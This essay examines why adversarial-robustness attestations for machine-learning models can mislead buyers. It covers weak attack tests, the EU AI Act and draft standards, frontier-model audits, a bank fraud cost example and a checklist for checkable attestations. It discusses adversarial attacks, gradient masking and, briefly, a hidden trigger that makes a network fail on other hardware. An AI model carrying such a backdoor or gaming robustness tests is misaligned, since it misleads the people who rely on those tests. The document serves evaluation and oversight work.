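A company that buys a model often has neither the staff nor the access to test it with attacks first, so it relies on an attestation, a signed statement that the system meets a robustness requirement. If the test behind the attestation is faulty, the attestation is unreliable too. Buyers also tend not to see the fault, because the people who pass the result on leave out the details.

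### From the test to the buyer

Suppose a developer tests an image classifier with 20 steps of PGD, the standard gradient attack. The classifier masks its gradients, so it still gets 60% of the images right under this attack. A better attack would leave it with 5%. The result then travels as follows:

1. The engineers record "60% robust accuracy, PGD, 20 steps, ℓ∞ 8/255".
2. The compliance department writes "adversarial robustness: tested, 60%".
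3. The auditor confirms that the test took place and that the report matches the engineers' records. A thorough auditor also reruns the developer's code and gets 60% again.
4. The buyer or regulator reads that an independent auditor has confirmed the system's robustness.

Nobody in this chain has lied or miscalculated. Rerunning the code would expose an invented result but not a weak attack, which would fail again. The number of attack steps, which might have made an expert suspicious, was left out at step 2 of the chain. Even with all the details, experts can miss such signs, as the peer reviewers of the Sabre defence did.

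Compliance checklists can leave out the details of robustness tests. *Article 15*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes a yes-or-no question about whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness test reports. A provider can truthfully answer yes regardless of which attack it used or what the result was.

### What the EU AI Act requires

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Paragraph 5 requires measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate" and describes them as inputs designed to make the model err. This description includes no norm or radius, so it covers stickers and reworded text as well as faint noise. The article does not specify an attack strength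 or what the attacker is assumed to know, and it does not require a proof of robustness.

The Act also uses "robustness" in a different sense from most of the research described so far. In paragraph 4 it means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, while paragraph 5 covers deliberate attacks under cybersecurity. Machine-learning researchers make a similar distinction. Nolte and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, describe non-adversarial robustness as often concerning shifts in the data, such as a change in the population a system serves. A provider could therefore have a good "robustness" report under the Act without testing any attacks, so a buyer worried about adversarial examples needs to ask for the cybersecurity tests.

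The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Parliament and Council postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, partly because the technical standards were late. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. A system already on the market when the rules start has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, however much attacks improve. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030.

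In a reply published by the European Ombudsman, the European Commission explains that manufacturers who rely on a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal are automatically deemed to comply with the law it covers. If such a standard accepted a weak attack test, every provider could use that test to show compliance.

In its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request*, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for standards in ten areas by 31 August 2025. Where applicable, these must include testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria". They must also reflect the state of the art, which the Commission defines as accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest research. This definition is sensible for most engineering, but a defence that does well against established attacks can do badly against a new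 one, as the networks with dummy classes did.

The first standard, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026, and the Official Journal cited it in October, according to Digital Policy Alert. It covers quality management, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. A company that follows it shows that it organises its work well, but not how many attacks its model withstands. The robustness standard is much further behind. DIN, the German standards body, lists it in *AI trustworthiness framework* as a separate project that began on 4 August 2026.

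The standard closest to adversarial examples is *prEN 18282*, a cybersecurity draft that CEN-CENELEC sent out for comment in May 2026 and plans to publish in January 2027. Its table of contents lists clauses on choosing relevant attacks, designing tests, stating what the attacker knows, and deciding what counts as a pass. The free sample shows only their headings, so readers have to buy the draft to learn whether it sets a minimum attack. The whole clause on adversarial testing runs from page 37 to page 38, which leaves little room for detailed settings.

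The draft states that it "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks". It lets a provider substitute another technique for one that is not reasonably attainable, if the provider justifies the substitution in its documentation. It also defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation, which is narrower than the Act's wording. A separate entry for "model evasion" covers other inputs that make the system behave incorrectly.

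In November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Greater transparency would help because outside researchers could attack a proposed test before it gained legal force.

Many systems will never have an outside auditor. Among the listed uses, independent bodies currently assess only biometric systems, such as face recognition, while the provider of a hiring system can do its own assessment. The 2026 regulation requires the outside bodies to state which kinds of AI they are competent to assess, using codes for categories such as text, images and generative AI, but no code covers skill in attacking these systems.

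The EU's AI Office has stronger powers over the systems it supervises directly, which include AI built into very large online platforms. It can order a company to give it access to a system and can appoint outside experts, so it could run new attacks rather than rely on reports of earlier ones.

### Standards that accept proofs

ISO/IEC 24029, an international series on the robustness of neural networks, covers both tests and proofs. Part 1, *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, surveys existing methods and discusses the largest region around an input in which a network stays stable, which is the same idea as a certified radius. Part 2 explains how to "select, apply and manage formal methods to prove robustness properties", in the wording of the European version, *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*. It does not set a radius that every product has to reach, so the label "assessed according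 to ISO/IEC 24029-2" means little without the property, the norm and the radius.

A third part of the ISO/IEC standard, still a draft, covers statistical methods. Its table of contents includes a chapter on measuring adversarial robustness and statistical reliability engineering, which estimates how often a system fails under random disturbances. This estimate is useful for sensor noise, but an attacker does not choose changes at random, and random sampling would almost certainly miss counterexamples as well hidden as those in SoundnessBench.

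Aviation regulators have gone further towards accepting proofs. In 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, a study of how proofs could support the approval of neural networks. Its main example was a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical part from sensor data. One property to prove was stability, meaning that a small, bounded disturbance in the readings changes the estimate only slightly. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning included formal methods among the possible ways to meet its objectives.

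The aviation work thus accepts a proof but doesn't require one, and the applicant has to define the disturbances for each system. It mainly addresses noise and faults, so it doesn't need to specify an attack strength. But a proof that covers every reading within a range also covers any reading an attacker chooses within that range. The AI Act affects aviation indirectly, because the Commission has to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts aviation rules. The 2026 regulation extended this duty to more parts of aviation law.

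### Audits of large AI developers

Two American arrangements require outside auditors for companies that build the most advanced AI models. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

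As reported, neither arrangement specifies how auditors should test robustness, and neither includes an attack strength, threat model or proof in its terms. Internal controls are a company's own procedures, so auditors could confirm that a developer ran the jailbreak tests it had promised without checking the quality of the attacks. Whether they do more will depend on the detailed standards and on which auditors the companies hire.

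### When 60% is really 5%

A false attestation does harm when it changes what an operator does. Suppose a bank uses a model to spot forged identity documents in photographs that customers upload. Criminals submit 1,000 forged documents a month, altering each image file to fool the model but keeping the changes within the limit used in the developer's test. Each forged document that the bank accepts costs it €200 on average. The bank pays staff €100,000 a month to review the documents that the model accepts, and they catch 90% of the forgeries among them.

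The developer now presents an attestation of 60% robust accuracy on forged documents. The bank compares its costs with and without the staff review. The last column shows the result if the bank knew the true figure was 5%.

| Per month | Robust accuracy 60% | Robust accuracy 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Forgeries accepted, no review | 400 | 950 |
| Forgeries accepted, with review | 40 | 95 |
| Total cost, no review | €80,000 | €190,000 |
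| Total cost, with review | €108,000 | €119,000 |

The bank ends the review because it costs more than it saves at 60%, but at 5% the bank should have kept it. Because of the attestation, criminals open 950 accounts a month instead of 95, and can use them to receive stolen money or take out loans. The bank loses €71,000 more a month than it would have with the review. Criminals who notice that nearly every forgery works will probably send more.

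The bank also misread the test result, which is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. The review saves more than it costs whenever robust accuracy is below about 44%, and the test had not ruled out a figure that low. The bank could reasonably have expected the true figure to be close to 60% only if the developer had used ordinary adversarial training.

An attack test can therefore justify keeping a safeguard much more easily than removing one. If the test had given 30%, the true figure would have been at most 30%, apart from sampling error, and the bank would have known to keep the review. To justify ending the review, the bank would have needed a lower bound above 44%. Only a mathematical certificate can give such a bound, and it holds only against forgers who stay within the certified limit.

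### What an attestation has to state

An attestation is checkable if an outsider with access to the model could try to disprove it. The table lists what a checkable attestation must include, with examples for the bank's model.

| Item | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Forged documents accepted as genuine; ℓ∞ changes up to 8/255; attacker knows the model's parameters | Nobody can tell which successful attack would refute the claim |
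| Attack budget | AutoAttack with default settings, then 1,000 steps and 20 restarts of an adapted attack, on 1,000 images | A 20-step test looks the same as a thorough one |
| Code | Attack code, settings and all altered images | A bug in the test stays hidden |
| Model version | A digital fingerprint of the model file; number format, software library and hardware | The developer tests one model and sells another |
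| Adaptive effort | Who designed attacks for this defence, for how long, and what they tried | Readers assume that someone tried |
| Expiry | 12 months, or earlier if the model changes or a better attack appears | An old result outlives the attacks it was based on |

Most of these items follow from good practice. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey of two decades of research, Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) recommend using strong adaptive attacks with stated settings and reporting accuracy with and without an attack under equal budgets. For attackers who can only send queries, the survey also recommends that testers disclose the limits on queries and computation.

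How well a tester adapted the attack to the defense is the hardest item to check, because they can spend three weeks on an ineffective approach. The attestation can include evidence that the attack works, such as the share of planted adversarial examples it found, but a flawed evaluation can still pass that check.

The model's fingerprint has to cover more than its parameters, because a hidden trigger can make the same network fail on a different machine. Adding an image-compression step before the model can also change the result without changing the model file.

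A twelve-month expiry is arbitrary, and it is too long now that AI agents can try adaptive attacks cheaply. Tying the expiry to events is more useful. *prEN 18282* has a clause on "life cycle triggers" for testing, where the publication of a new attack would fit naturally.

Developers who object that publishing the model would give away their product and help attackers can let an auditor keep a copy instead. The auditor can release the model's fingerprint and the test results, and run attacks that outsiders submit. The developer still has to accept that one of those attacks may succeed.

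### Whether imperfect attestations help

The best argument for attestations is that without them there is often no test at all. Even a fixed minimum test would catch many bad claims, as AutoAttack did when Croce and Hein first ran it on published models. An auditor could run the same package without designing any attacks. A signature also makes someone responsible for the claim, and the AI Office can fine companies that give misleading answers to its requests for information.

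The argument against these certifications is that developers learn to pass the test. If a product must withstand a fixed attack before it can be sold, a defence that happens to disrupt that attack has a commercial advantage over one that is more robust. Tekeste and colleagues point out that governance frameworks provide "no direct technical assurances". A buyer may still treat an official document as a technical assurance and drop other precautions, as Cullen and colleagues fear may happen with mathematical certificates.

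There can be no evidence of how developers will respond to the AI Act's high-risk rules until those rules apply, but academic publishing offers a rough precedent. Tramèr and colleagues found that once reviewers expected adaptive attacks, developers included them but did not do them well. The RobustBench leaderboard, which runs the same attack on every model, has a better record. A regulator could do the same if it required developers to submit the model, or provide access to it, along with the report.
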